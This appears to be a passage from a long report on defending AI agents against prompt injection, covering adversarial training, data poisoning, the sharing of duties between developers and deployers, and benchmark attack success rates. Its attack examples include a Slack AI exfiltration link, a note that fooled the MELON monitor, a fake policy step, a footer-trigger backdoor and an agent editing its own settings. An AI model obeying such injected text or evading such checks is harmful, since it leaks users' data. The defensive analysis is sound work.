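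Training a model against a more successful attacker does not necessarily make it a better defender. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts during training and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. Yet the model fell for 47.5% of the strongest unseen attacks after training on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. Both attackers tended to find one trick and reword it, so training on thousands of their examples might fix only one weakness. PIPETTE instead rewards an attacking model for successes that its earlier strategies do not explain. *CoER* (2026) also aims for variety. It starts its attacking model on a diverse set of successful attacks, then trains the attacker and defender against current and past versions of each other.

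A company that buys a finished assistant cannot do most of this. It cannot change the model's weights, and OpenAI does not show outsiders the full reasoning that its own attacking model uses. Open models are a partial exception. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues have released their trained models for commercial use, so a company that runs its own model can adopt one without training anything.

### Teaching a model to reason about what it reads

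A model that ignores every instruction in outside text also ignores the ones the user wants it to follow. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasAlign*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to complete the tasks in an email from Alice, which asks for a personalised message based on a résumé. A model trained with Meta-SecAlign replied that it could see no tasks in the email. It had learned to disregard instructions in that part of its input, even though the user had authorised Alice's.

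Several methods from 2026 train models to reason before they act. ReasAlign trains a model to break down the user's request, identify any conflicting instruction in the outside text, and then continue with the original task. A second model scores possible reasoning steps and picks the best. On a benchmark where the outside text often contains helpful instructions, ReasAlign completed 94.6% of tasks, compared with 56.4% for Meta-SecAlign.

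*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RETA, a method that trains the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, because an attacker who keeps rewording an email still cannot change what the user asked for. Training rewards the model for rejecting the injected task, finishing the user's task and showing this reasoning. The check would have stopped the resignation letter, if the model applied it correctly. It would probably not stop the forged invoice, because the employee asked for confirmed invoices to be forwarded.

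Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning trains a model using its own mistakes. Wang, Li and colleagues insert attacks into recordings of successfully completed tasks and sample the actions the model would take at each step. A stronger model then explains why the correct action is better than the sampled actions, and what those actions might have led to. They train the original model to produce the explanation followed by the correct action.

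The method is much less effective when its explanations don't compare the model's proposed actions with the correct one. In a test on Qwen3-8B against an attacker trained specifically to beat it, the attack success rate was 17% with the full method and 65% when the explanations still identified the injection but left out the comparison. The protection also depends on the model reasoning while it works. On AgentDojo, turning that reasoning off raised the attack success rate from 1.05% to 14.33%, close to the original model's 16.97%. A deployer who disabled reasoning to save time or money could remove most of the protection without realising it.

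### "You can't patch a brain"

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff argues that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a prompt injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks. He says that someone who fixes a bug in ordinary software can be 99.99% sure that it is gone, while someone who tries to fix one in a model can be 99.99% sure that it is still there. The percentages are rhetorical, but he reasons that there are far too many possible prompts to test, and that blocking one wording leaves others. He concludes that an organisation needs someone who understands the problem, "probably not a classical security person, but rather an AI researcher".

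He also thinks agents are harder to defend than chatbots. A developer can tell a chatbot never to explain how to make a bomb, but cannot tell an email assistant never to send email. The assistant has to judge when sending is appropriate, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

Most of the practical advice in the same post, however, is conventional security. Schulhoff says this kind of attack will not be a concern in 99% of deployments. A chatbot without tools or data can do little harm that a user could not do elsewhere. A system that looks up documents needs correct permissions, and an agent that runs code needs a sandbox and no access to external data. He says most of the prompt injection vulnerabilities he sees come from poor cybersecurity practice. He argues that enterprise engineers cannot be expected to solve the problem of robustness itself when the best AI researchers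 have failed to.

An AI researcher at an ordinary company would therefore be unable to repair the model, and would mostly recommend permissions and sandboxes. They could still help to identify dangerous deployments and judge vendors' claims. Schulhoff suggests retraining the existing security team as an alternative to bringing in an expert. The notes to a podcast interview with him, Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, describe the solution as merging classical cybersecurity expertise with AI knowledge. That description fits his practical advice better than the slogan does.

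The results above suggest that training can make many attacks fail more often, but cannot guarantee that any particular attack will fail. The slogan that nobody can patch a model therefore seems too absolute. It also undermines the case for training, because it implies that the people who train a model cannot patch it either.

Schulhoff probably underestimates the risk to systems that look up documents. SecAlign describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Slack AI, an assistant that searches a company's messages. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel. When another user asked about confidential information in a private channel, the assistant retrieved both messages and followed the attacker's instruction. It produced a link with the confidential information encoded in the address, and clicking the link sent that information to the attacker. The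 user was allowed to read both channels, so correct permissions on the data would not have prevented the attack.

Schulhoff has also withdrawn one of his arguments about permissions. He originally wrote in the post that CaMeL, a system-level defence, fails when a task requires both reading and sending email. In February 2026 he added that this mischaracterised CaMeL and that the attack he described does not work against it. CaMeL plans the task before the agent reads any outside text, so the text cannot change the plan. This weakens the claim that an attacker can always misuse the permissions of a useful agent.

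Schulhoff has a commercial interest in the subject, since he sells courses and a certification in AI red teaming and his company offers private testing and advice. His advice to find an expert or retrain staff helps that business, but he also tells most organisations that they have little to worry about, which does not help it.

### Attacks on training data and trained models

Some older attacks belong more clearly to machine learning because they target the training process or what a model has learned. (Adversarial examples do neither, since they fool a finished model. Schulhoff mentions tape on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car miss it, and knows of no real-world attack of this type.)

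In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to make the model behave as the attacker wants. This may make the model worse in general, or it may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a company trains its email assistant on past decisions about which invoices were genuine. A supplier could send hundreds of small, honest invoices with the same odd phrase in the footer. The model might learn to associate the phrase with genuine invoices, so a later fraudulent invoice with that footer would look safe. Training the model to ignore instructions hidden in emails would not help, because the fraudulent invoice would contain none. The company would have to find the misleading examples and retrain the model, whereas if an attacker had only planted a false document in a folder that the assistant searches, deleting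 the document would be enough.

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data. For example, a face recognition system may report how confident it is that a picture shows a named person. The attacker starts with a blank image and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping those that raise the score, until the image resembles that person. A related attack, membership inference, tests whether a particular record was in the training data. A record's presence can itself be sensitive if, for example, the data came from patients at a clinic. In data extraction, attackers get a language model to repeat passages from its training data.

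An organisation's exposure depends mainly on whether it trains models, and on what data.

| Organisation | Exposure to data poisoning | Exposure to inversion and extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that trains on public web data | High, because outsiders can write some of the data | Depends on how much personal or confidential material the data contains |
| Company that fine-tunes a model on its own records | Depends on whether customers, suppliers or other outsiders can influence those records | High if the records are confidential and outsiders can query the model |
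| Company that runs a downloaded model unchanged | Inherits any poisoning from earlier training | Its own records are not in the model |
| Company that buys a finished assistant | Inherits any poisoning from the vendor's model | Low, unless the vendor trains on customers' data |

Conventional security staff can handle part of the defence. They can control who may change the training data, record where each example came from, and limit how often outsiders can query the model. But detecting poisoned examples takes machine learning expertise, as does applying differential privacy, a training technique that adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the model.

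## The case for dividing responsibility between developers and deployers

A third view is that model developers and their customers should each answer for the parts of an agent they control, because neither can secure it alone. A developer cannot know what every customer will connect to its model, and customers who buy the model as a finished service cannot retrain it. The Frontier Model Forum takes this position in its June 2026 brief, which divides the work among five groups.

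| Group | What the brief expects | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate how customers will use the model, assess the risks, and keep working on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning (planting false information in an agent's stored memory) | Train the model to ignore the hidden passage |
| Deployers | Use sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring, checks on inputs and outputs, and audit logs | Limit what the assistant can search and whom it can write to |
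| Tool and harness providers | No specific duty | Could build in an approval step before sending |
| Third parties, such as merchants and websites | May be able to detect how much authority an agent has | A payment site could refuse an agent with no authority to pay |
| Users | Choose the agent's tasks and permissions | Decide whether to connect the mailbox at all |

The gap in the third row matters because the harness and tools are where software can check an agent's requests. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum calls the harness a natural point for monitoring and enforcement, but it doesn't say who must put the controls there.

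The Forum's members are AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in how much responsibility their customers accept. Its list for deployers consists of established methods that a company could be blamed for not using, while much of the developers' list is unfinished research. This difference may just reflect the state of the technology. The brief is only advice, and mostly describes what each group "can" do.

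### Designing the model and the system together

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that a well-designed system can make the model's security task much easier, which is a technical reason for developers and deployers to share the work. Most of the group work at the chip maker NVIDIA, and it includes Kai Greshake, who demonstrated the hidden web page attack in 2023.

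Defences that fix an agent's plan in advance, as CaMeL does, can leave the agent stuck when conditions change. Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales figures, but the address it planned to use has been replaced. If the agent cannot change its plan, it may repeat the failed request and never finish. Changing the plan often requires new permissions, so the policy that sets those permissions has to change as well.

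A fixed policy can also be too strict and too lax at once. One of CaMeL's rules allows a payment only if the recipient's details come from the user. The rule blocks "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com" when the details are in the bill. But if the user asks the agent to "Pay Joe back" for a bouquet, the agent may look up the price online, and an attacker could plant a higher price on the page. The money still goes to Joe, so the rule allows the inflated payment.

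The system therefore has to check, during the task, whether a new action or permission fits the user's request. Xiang and colleagues think ordinary code often cannot make this check and a model sometimes must. They would protect that model by restricting its inputs and the decisions it may make.

They write one step of an agent's work as

e = (a, I, O)

where *a* is an action, *I* its inputs and *O* its outputs. A plan is a series of such steps. A policy is a function π, with π(e) = 1 if the step is allowed. In the email example, the employee might ask the assistant to answer a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice. The design could then work as follows:

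1. A planning model reads only the employee's request. It plans to read the supplier's message, find the invoice and draft a reply. The policy allows access to that message and the invoices folder, and allows mail only to the supplier.
2. A second model carries out the plan and reads the supplier's message, including any hidden passage. Ordinary code checks each action it requests against the policy.
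3. The message mentions a purchase order in another folder, so the second model requests access. The software turns the request into a short record containing the folder, the type of access, the employee's task and the source of the request.
4. A judging model sees this record but not the email. It approves the change, refuses it or asks the employee.

If the hidden passage makes the second model request a search for the planned acquisition, the judging model only has to decide whether answering an invoice query requires that search. It never receives the attacker's wording. Developers could therefore train and test a model for this narrow decision, instead of needing one that resists every possible text in every possible task.

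Some risk remains because the second model still reads the email, so the attacker can influence what it requests. A request for a folder with a plausible name might get through. The forged purchasing confirmation described earlier probably would too, since forwarding the invoice needs no unusual permission. Xiang and colleagues accept that a design that includes a model cannot offer a complete guarantee. They aim to make simple attacks unlikely to succeed and sophisticated ones difficult to carry out. Their position paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how much easier the narrow task is.

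Some existing measurements of defences may be misleading. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Meta-SecAlign, require the agent to change its plan or policy. A defence that forbids such changes can therefore score well and still fail on longer or less predictable tasks.

A person must make some decisions, however good the model is. For example, if an employee asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, the model cannot learn from training what that employee considers urgent.

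In this design, the model developer trains the judging model, and the assistant's vendor builds the software that keeps raw email away from it. The deployer supplies the facts the policy depends on, such as which suppliers are verified, and the staff who settle unclear cases. A company buying a finished assistant cannot build any of this, but it can ask the vendor whether the component that approves new permissions also reads untrusted text.

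### Is AI security a cloud problem?

In CyberScoop's *AI security’s ‘Great Wall’ problem*, David Schwed, chief operating officer of the AI infrastructure company SVRN, argues against treating AI security as mainly a cloud infrastructure problem. He considers cloud security necessary, but says an AI system also depends on open-source libraries, data pipelines, plug-ins and people who can change them. A company that hosts a model on its own servers didn't choose the model's training data. An agent can also do harm using only the permissions it was given.

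The email attack supports his last point, since it works even on perfectly secure servers. His statistical evidence is weaker. He cites a report by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks that 99% of organisations experienced at least one attack on an AI system in the past year, and concludes that they are defending the wrong boundaries. But the figure counts attacks whether or not they succeeded. Nearly every company receives phishing emails, however good its defences are, so being attacked doesn't show that an organisation is defending the wrong boundaries.

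Schwed's remedies are more familiar than his argument suggests. He would:

- treat agents' accounts like those of privileged users, with access granted only when needed;
- require approval for high-impact actions;
- record who changes an agent's permissions, tools or data sources;
- trace each action back to the text that led to it.

Limiting access or requiring approval could stop the theft in the email example. Tracing wouldn't prevent it, but would let an investigator connect an apparently normal message to the supplier's email. A record of changes would help little here, though it could expose an attack like the one on Amp, in which the agent edited its own settings.

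Identity and security staff already apply most of these measures to human administrators. Someone who counts permissions and approval as "infrastructure" could accept nearly all of them, so much of the dispute is about what the word means. A real difference remains over the supply chain, because access controls cannot reveal whether someone planted a backdoor in a model during training. Schwed wants companies to consider training data and evaluation when they assess threats, which requires some knowledge of machine learning.

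### How official texts divide the duties

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) became the basis for a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, and the UK planned to revise its code to match it. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, said in January that the revision would come soon, but the government's web page for the code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed no update in May.

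Both texts use "developer" for anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system. A "system operator" is an organisation that deploys AI in its own infrastructure. A company that builds its own email assistant on someone else's model is therefore both, even if it has never trained a model. A company that only uses other firms' AI components is probably just an operator.

Eleven of the thirteen principles in the ETSI standard apply primarily to both developers and operators. Documentation of data, models and prompts is the only principle assigned mainly to developers. ETSI names no primary party for communication with users, though most of the detailed requirements fall on operators.

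ETSI's detailed requirements are often clearer. Operators must log what the system and its users do and, with the developers' support, test the system before deployment. Developers must provide security updates where possible. Both must ensure that an AI system has only the permissions it needs on other systems. But ETSI only recommends that developers share their test findings with operators, who need them to judge a model's weaknesses.

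Under the standard, developers who cannot resolve a threat must tell operators, who must in turn tell users. The National Cyber Security Centre's advice treats prompt injection as such a threat, and the advice aligns with the standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. So the vendor should warn the company that an email can mislead its assistant, and the company should plan for this and warn its staff.

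The EU's AI Act has legal force but applies more narrowly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to deceive a model. The main duty falls on the provider, roughly the company that puts the system on the market. ETSI notes that developers under its standard can be providers under the Act, and that operators can become providers if they change a system. *A world first* (ETSI, 2026) presents the standard as a way to support the Act's cybersecurity rules.

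An ordinary email assistant would probably not count as high-risk, a category that covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them, so companies need to check which date applies.

American guidance on agents is less complete. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing "control overlays", which adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposes overlays for generative and predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST's project page offers an annotated outline for predictive AI but still lists the agent use cases as proposed.

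NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. Its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. Comments on the paper closed on 2 April 2026. The Frontier Model Forum explains that existing systems may not be enough because they assume that software behaves predictably and acts for a single authenticated person or machine. The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's work is not binding but often influences regulators and purchasing requirements.

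### Which duties need machine learning knowledge

ETSI doesn't sort its requirements by expertise, but the tasks themselves give a fair indication.

| Requirement in the ETSI standard | Who has it | Machine learning knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grant only necessary permissions on other systems | Developers and operators | Little |
| Log system and user actions | Operators | Little |
| Rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use | Developers and operators | Enough to choose a relevant test and interpret the result |
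| Analyse threats, which should include poisoning and model inversion | Developers and operators | Substantial for a company that trains or fine-tunes models; otherwise enough to question a vendor |
| Check that outputs do not expose the model or its training data (recommended) | Developers | Substantial |
| Monitor the system's internal states where useful (recommended) | Developers and operators | Substantial if this means the model's internals, which also requires access to them |

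Operators can therefore meet many of their duties with existing security staff. Evaluation is the main exception, because even a company that trains no models must rerun tests on the models it plans to use. It could hire someone for this, and ETSI recommends independent security testers whose skills suit the system. If a vendor supplies only a finished assistant, the customer can test how the whole product behaves but may be unable to test the model separately.

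### What 272 experts said about responsibility

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who should address 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Experts rated each group's responsibility from 1 to 5, but only for risks they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 103 claimed expertise in the security vulnerabilities of AI systems.

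Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings for most risks, and deployers received moderate to high ratings for many.

One expert rejected what they described as the consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. They said the vulnerability lies in the whole AI system, and argued that deployers must manage it because "no system is expected to secure itself". In their view, a developer that runs its own model as a service is also a deployer. Another participant noted that a model processes an administrator's text and a user's text in the same way. They concluded that only safeguards outside the model can reduce the risk, and that these will sometimes fail.

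The ratings cannot settle this disagreement. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, and asked for a single score. An expert might give developers a 5 because they have the most skill, while agreeing that deployers should set the permissions. The category also combined flaws in AI systems, software development tools and hardware, which different people would fix. The researchers acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not resolve it. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

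### When everyone is responsible

The main objection to dividing responsibility is that everyone may leave the work to someone else. Saeri and colleagues call this an "accountability sink". If the email assistant leaks the acquisition plans, the model developer can say it warned customers about prompt injection, the vendor can say the company chose the permissions, and the company can say it used the vendor's defaults. The employee may also have approved the message. The ETSI standard would not clearly settle the argument, because it makes both developers and operators responsible for limiting permissions.

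Saeri and colleagues reply that several responsible parties can also provide several layers of defence. To prevent parties from using shared responsibility as an excuse, they would leave primary responsibility with general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, and have everyone else add protection. They concede that competition may discourage developers from taking precautions and lead them to lobby for weaker rules. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how best to hold anyone accountable.

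Their reply is more convincing about training than about permissions. Only the model developer can improve a proprietary model, so it makes sense to hold the developer responsible for doing so. But the developer may not know that a customer's assistant can search the acquisitions team's files. Making the developer primarily responsible for a leak of those files would put the duty on a company that could not have removed the assistant's access.

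It is better to give each control one owner, chosen from those able to change it. For the email assistant, the vendor could own the default settings and the approval step, while the company owns the account's permissions and the list of allowed recipients. The company would also have to name someone internally to be responsible for its controls, which surveys suggest some organisations do not do. The contract with the vendor could record this division and state who pays if a control fails. ETSI recommends that contracts with users set out how developers and operators will help after an incident, but it does not specify who should pay.

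## Can a model's resistance to attack serve as a security boundary?

A company can rely on the model developer's share of the work only to the extent that trained models resist attack. A security boundary has to hold against someone who knows how it works and keeps trying. If a model could provide one, the company in the email example could leave its assistant free to search and send, because the hidden passage would never work.

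Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that report their tests of a model at release. The rates fell sharply between late 2025 and September 2026, but they jumped when testers used better attacks.

### Falling rates on changing tests

In late 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against strong prompt injections. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and an attacker with a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

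The figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, look far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, again on a Gray Swan benchmark. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5% within fifteen attempts. The best result from another company was 16.5%, for Muse Spark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%.

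However, the Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 figures come from different benchmarks. The Opus 4.5 figures almost certainly come from Agent Red Teaming, which Anthropic stopped reporting because its models were scoring close to perfectly. The replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, uses 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition that had worked well across several models, and it allows fifteen attempts instead of a hundred. The fall from 33.6% to 2.0% therefore reflects both better models and a different test. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is smaller but more trustworthy, because both models faced the same attacks.

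Results on the older benchmark also suggest some progress. In *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne reports that a single attack on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time, and that the rate stayed near zero after a hundred attempts.

Opus 5's figure of 2.0% more than doubled in about two months. By September, Gray Swan had expanded the new benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic reported that an attacker beat Opus 5 within fifteen attempts 4.8% of the time. The new attacks probably explain much of the rise, although the set-up had also changed. Safety classifiers could now pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which answered instead of Opus 5. On the same test, the new Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0%.

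Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but other companies' public services may have had such protections switched on. Attacks from the competition also tend to work best on the models they were developed against, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its September results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. Attacks on an email assistant are of the second kind.

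Not every new model has improved on the last. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes outside researchers' finding that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable setbacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Those figures are already a generation old, because newer models have come out since, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The system card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again has a section on prompt injection.

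### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, so the attempts were not independent.

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack never succeeds in 37% of scenarios and succeeds about 7.5% of the time in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%, but even after many attempts the attack can succeed in at most 63% of scenarios.

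| Attempts | If every scenario were equally hard | If 37% were impossible | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The match is close, but this example has two adjustable numbers and only three results to fit, so other mixtures would fit as well. Similarity between attacks could have the same effect. If an attacker's first ten messages all use one trick that the model resists, ten failures are hardly more informative than one.

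An average can therefore mislead the company that runs the email assistant. In the example, an attacker who picks one of the vulnerable scenarios succeeds 54% of the time within ten attempts and almost always within a hundred. The company needs to know which group its assistant belongs to, and it cannot learn this from a single percentage for the whole benchmark.

A test with a hundred attempts also cannot distinguish a very hard scenario from an impossible one. Suppose each attempt on the 37% of scenarios that seem impossible has a one in ten thousand chance of success. The share of scenarios in which an attack had succeeded would then be 63.4% instead of 63.0% after a hundred attempts, and 86% after ten thousand.

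Attackers can also spread their attempts over many targets. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand independent attempts would produce one success on average, and a 63% chance of at least one. But copies of one email read by the same model are far from independent, so most may fail or most may work. Attackers therefore have a good reason to spend time finding an email that works before sending it to anyone.

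### Coding, computer use and the browser

Attack success rates also depend on how the agent works. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, did badly when it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If the February test also had 14 scenarios, the safeguards prevented attacks from succeeding in three of them.

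In a restricted coding environment, the same model had an attack success rate of 0% after 200 attempts, with or without safeguards, according to a summary by SuperAlign. Someone who read only that result might think the model was immune to attack.

Coding was no longer the safer setting in July, when Anthropic reported that an automated attacker had beaten Opus 5 at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios but in only 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios. On Gray Swan's expanded benchmark in September, computer use was again the weakest setting. Attackers beat Fable 5.1 within fifteen attempts 4.1% of the time in computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. A result for one kind of agent is a poor guide to another, and the ranking can change with the attacks.

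The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the most striking result, that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each, but only with "auto mode" switched on. Auto mode adds two guardrails to the model. One inspects incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other can block a dangerous action before the agent takes it.

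| Model, reasoning before it acts | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 was much harder to attack than Opus 4.8, so training clearly helped. But with auto mode, no attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 either, although attacks on the model alone had succeeded in more than half the scenarios. This suggests that the zero success rate is mainly due to the guardrails.

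The result also covers only these particular attacks. The 129 scenarios were not a random sample of what real attackers do, and even if they had been, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic writes in its September card that testers first developed its browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on later models. If the July test worked the same way, nobody had designed its attacks to get past auto mode.

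### *The Attacker Moves Second*

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed that the gap between the two results can be very large. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, most of whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

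Their attacks all followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- a gradient method, which uses the model's internal calculations to choose better words;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a second model to write attacks;
- a search in which a language model suggests changes to the most successful attacks so far;
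- an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best. Some of the defences target jailbreaks instead of prompt injection.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text to the prompt, for example to mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
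| Training the model on examples of attacks | StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% for Meta-SecAlign, 100% for the other two |
| Filtering text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Running a secret check that the attacker supposedly does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

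Meta-SecAlign is the clearest example. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded against it about 2% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues used their search method on the same benchmark, their attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

The successful attacks were often simple. Prompt Sandwiching is a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following the request. One attack bypassed this by claiming that a security policy required the agent to invite an outsider to the company's Slack workspace before it could continue. Repeating the request does not help when the injected instruction is framed as a step towards fulfilling it.

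MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent tries to take the same actions both times, they must have come from the material, not the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The attackers added a note telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore their instructions, so the harmful action appeared in the first run but not the second. The search method had succeeded 76% of the time even without information about how MELON worked.

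People did better than software. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants, taken together, in all of them. (A crowd of several hundred is a generous standard for "an attacker".)

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, and deliberately did not study how hard it was to break. They gave their attackers plentiful computing power and, in the tests of filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. None of the twelve defences restricted the agent's permissions, so the results are not evidence against access controls.

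The results for StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which train on fixed attacks, do not carry over directly to the newest commercial models. Nasr and colleagues say that in earlier work on images, training produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks kept improving along with the model, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI now trains its models against live attackers in roughly this way.

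### Stronger attackers since then

Some developers have since tested their defences, including Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning, against attackers that adapt. Anthropic's 2026 system cards cite Nasr and colleagues as a warning against static benchmarks, and report results from an automated attacker called Shade alongside them.

Gray Swan, which makes Shade, trains it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then runs Shade unchanged on newer models, with 200 attempts at each scenario. In September, Gray Swan also tried a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

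| Test, with the model reasoning before it acts | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Original Shade, July | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.31% of attempts, 7 of 40 scenarios |
| Original Shade, September | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 0.3% of attempts, 7 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger Shade, September | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | 19.47% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |

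Sonnet 5 gives the cleaner comparison because no other model answered in its place in the September run of the original Shade. Its attack success rate rose about 65-fold when the attacker improved. With reasoning turned off, the number of scenarios broken rose from 4 to all 40. The table shows that Opus 5 was more robust on one test and Sonnet 5 on the others, so calling either model "more robust" means little without naming the test.

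The figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are harder to interpret because Anthropic runs a classifier that screens requests for hacking misuse and passes suspicious ones to Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but Opus 4.8 had written the response in every successful case. No attack worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. It hardly matters to the user which model failed. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had made the product easier to attack in another way, and testing the main model alone could not have revealed this.

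Anthropic also reran the test with its probes, the guardrails that inspect incoming material. For Fable 5.1, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios, down from 38. For Opus 5, the share fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, and the attacker still broke all 40. The probes would stop most one-off attacks, but they made almost no difference to whether an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded.

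Anthropic reasonably regards the stronger Shade as a stress test rather than a forecast. Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker usually does not know how the target has set up its agent. A real attacker who tries repeatedly is also more likely to be noticed.

### Uneconomic attacks, or a determined attacker

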